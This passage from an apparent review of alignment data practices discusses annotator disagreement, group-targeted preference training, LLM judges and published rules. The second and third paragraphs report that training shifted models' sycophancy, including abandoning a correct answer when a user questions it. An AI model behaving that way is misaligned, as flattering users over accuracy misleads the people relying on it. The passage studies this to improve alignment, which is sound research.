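Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when they trained on every rating, by 0.158 when they used a majority vote, and by 0.039 when they kept only the answers on which everyone agreed. They conclude that disagreement contains useful information about safety. But averaging the ratings, which removes the record of who disagreed, reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from preserving how toxic people found an answer overall, rather than from preserving minority views.

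Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, trained four small models to give the opinions of 13 US groups, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. They used opinion survey answers, which a language model rewrote as chatbot replies. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the models chose a given group's answer 29 per cent of the time before this training and 41 per cent after DPO training on that group. Models trained on other groups chose it 28 per cent of the time.

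Every group's match improved, but women gained about three times as much as men, and Democrats' lead over Republicans roughly doubled. Training also changed the models' sycophancy, their tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In one test, researchers checked whether the model abandoned a correct answer when a user questioned it. The changes in sycophancy differed from group to group and often cancelled out when averaged, even though the test questions gave no hint of the user's identity.

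The models learnt only each group's most common answer. If 45 per cent of women choose one option, 40 per cent another and 15 per cent a third, the model trained to represent women learns the first and treats the other two as wrong. Dividing people into groups can stop men from outvoting women, but women who choose a less common answer are still outvoted by other women.

### Models that judge answers

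Developers now often use a language model instead of annotators to judge which answer is better or whether an answer breaks a rule. Researchers check the judge by comparing some of its verdicts with people's, but who those people are varies a great deal. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) relied on two of its own researchers, who labelled 150 responses. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) recruited six annotators, who labelled 30 responses each, and the judge agreed with them 86.7 per cent of the time.

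*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) reports that the model Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with a human annotator on 711 of 720 items. The annotator had not seen the model's verdicts. The task was to decide whether a response favoured one candidate, the other or neither. That question usually has a clear answer, so one careful person may be enough to check the model. If the task were to decide whether a joke was offensive, the same result would show only that the model's verdicts matched one person's taste.

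Average agreement can also hide whether a judge favours one annotator. Suppose two annotators disagree on 20 of 100 answers, and the judge matches their shared verdict on the other 80. If the judge always matches the first annotator on the disputed answers, it agrees with that annotator 100 per cent of the time and with the other 80 per cent, an average of 90. If it matches each annotator on half the disputed answers, the average is also 90. *EUDAIMONIA* lists the agreement for each annotator separately, which would reveal the imbalance in the first case.

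*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested LLM judges against the range of answers given by different groups. Judges given no demographic information tended to match White, college-educated annotators. Telling a judge to answer as a member of another group made little difference on average in models trained to follow instructions. A developer who wants another group's view therefore cannot rely on such a prompt and should check the judge's answers against that group's own labels.

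Model judges can save annotators a great deal of repetitive work and apply a written rule to far more answers than people could read. But Munir and colleagues warn that once models produce millions of labels, people can check only a small sample. If developers then train new models on those labels, the next judge may learn a bias that the sample didn't reveal.

### The case for screening and published rules

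Selecting annotators who agree with the researchers can be a sensible way to exclude people who click at random or misunderstand the task. There is some evidence that combining labels also helps. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators comparing summaries agreed with one another 72 per cent of the time. Taking the most common choice of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent.

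If annotators had disagreed with the researchers independently and with the same probability on every comparison, a majority vote among three annotators would have raised agreement to about 81 per cent. The smaller gain suggests that some comparisons were harder than others, or that annotators sometimes shared a preference that the researchers did not.

Developers can avoid screening labellers for taste by testing candidates only on comparisons with a defensible answer, as with gold questions. Ouyang and colleagues suggest having several people label the same examples to find where they disagree, and giving more weight to members of a minority when a text particularly affects that group. Both steps would cost more than a single label per comparison, and the second would require the developer to decide whose views deserve extra weight.

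Developers can also defend their influence by publishing the rules they want a model to follow. Outsiders can object to a published rule more easily than to a preference hidden in thousands of comparisons. For example, Ouyang and colleagues disclosed that annotators had to put helpfulness before truthfulness during training, so readers can argue that this was the wrong order. Constitutional AI, a method in which developers specify principles in advance, allows the same scrutiny if the principles are published, although Ali and colleagues object that it bypasses human disagreement.

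Published rules are less useful if the decisions that matter are made elsewhere. The researchers' answers in InstructGPT's chat room could settle cases the written instructions did not cover, and the comparisons in the screening test helped determine who was hired. A developer could publish a sample of these answers and comparisons, with private details removed, to show outsiders how it applied its rules.
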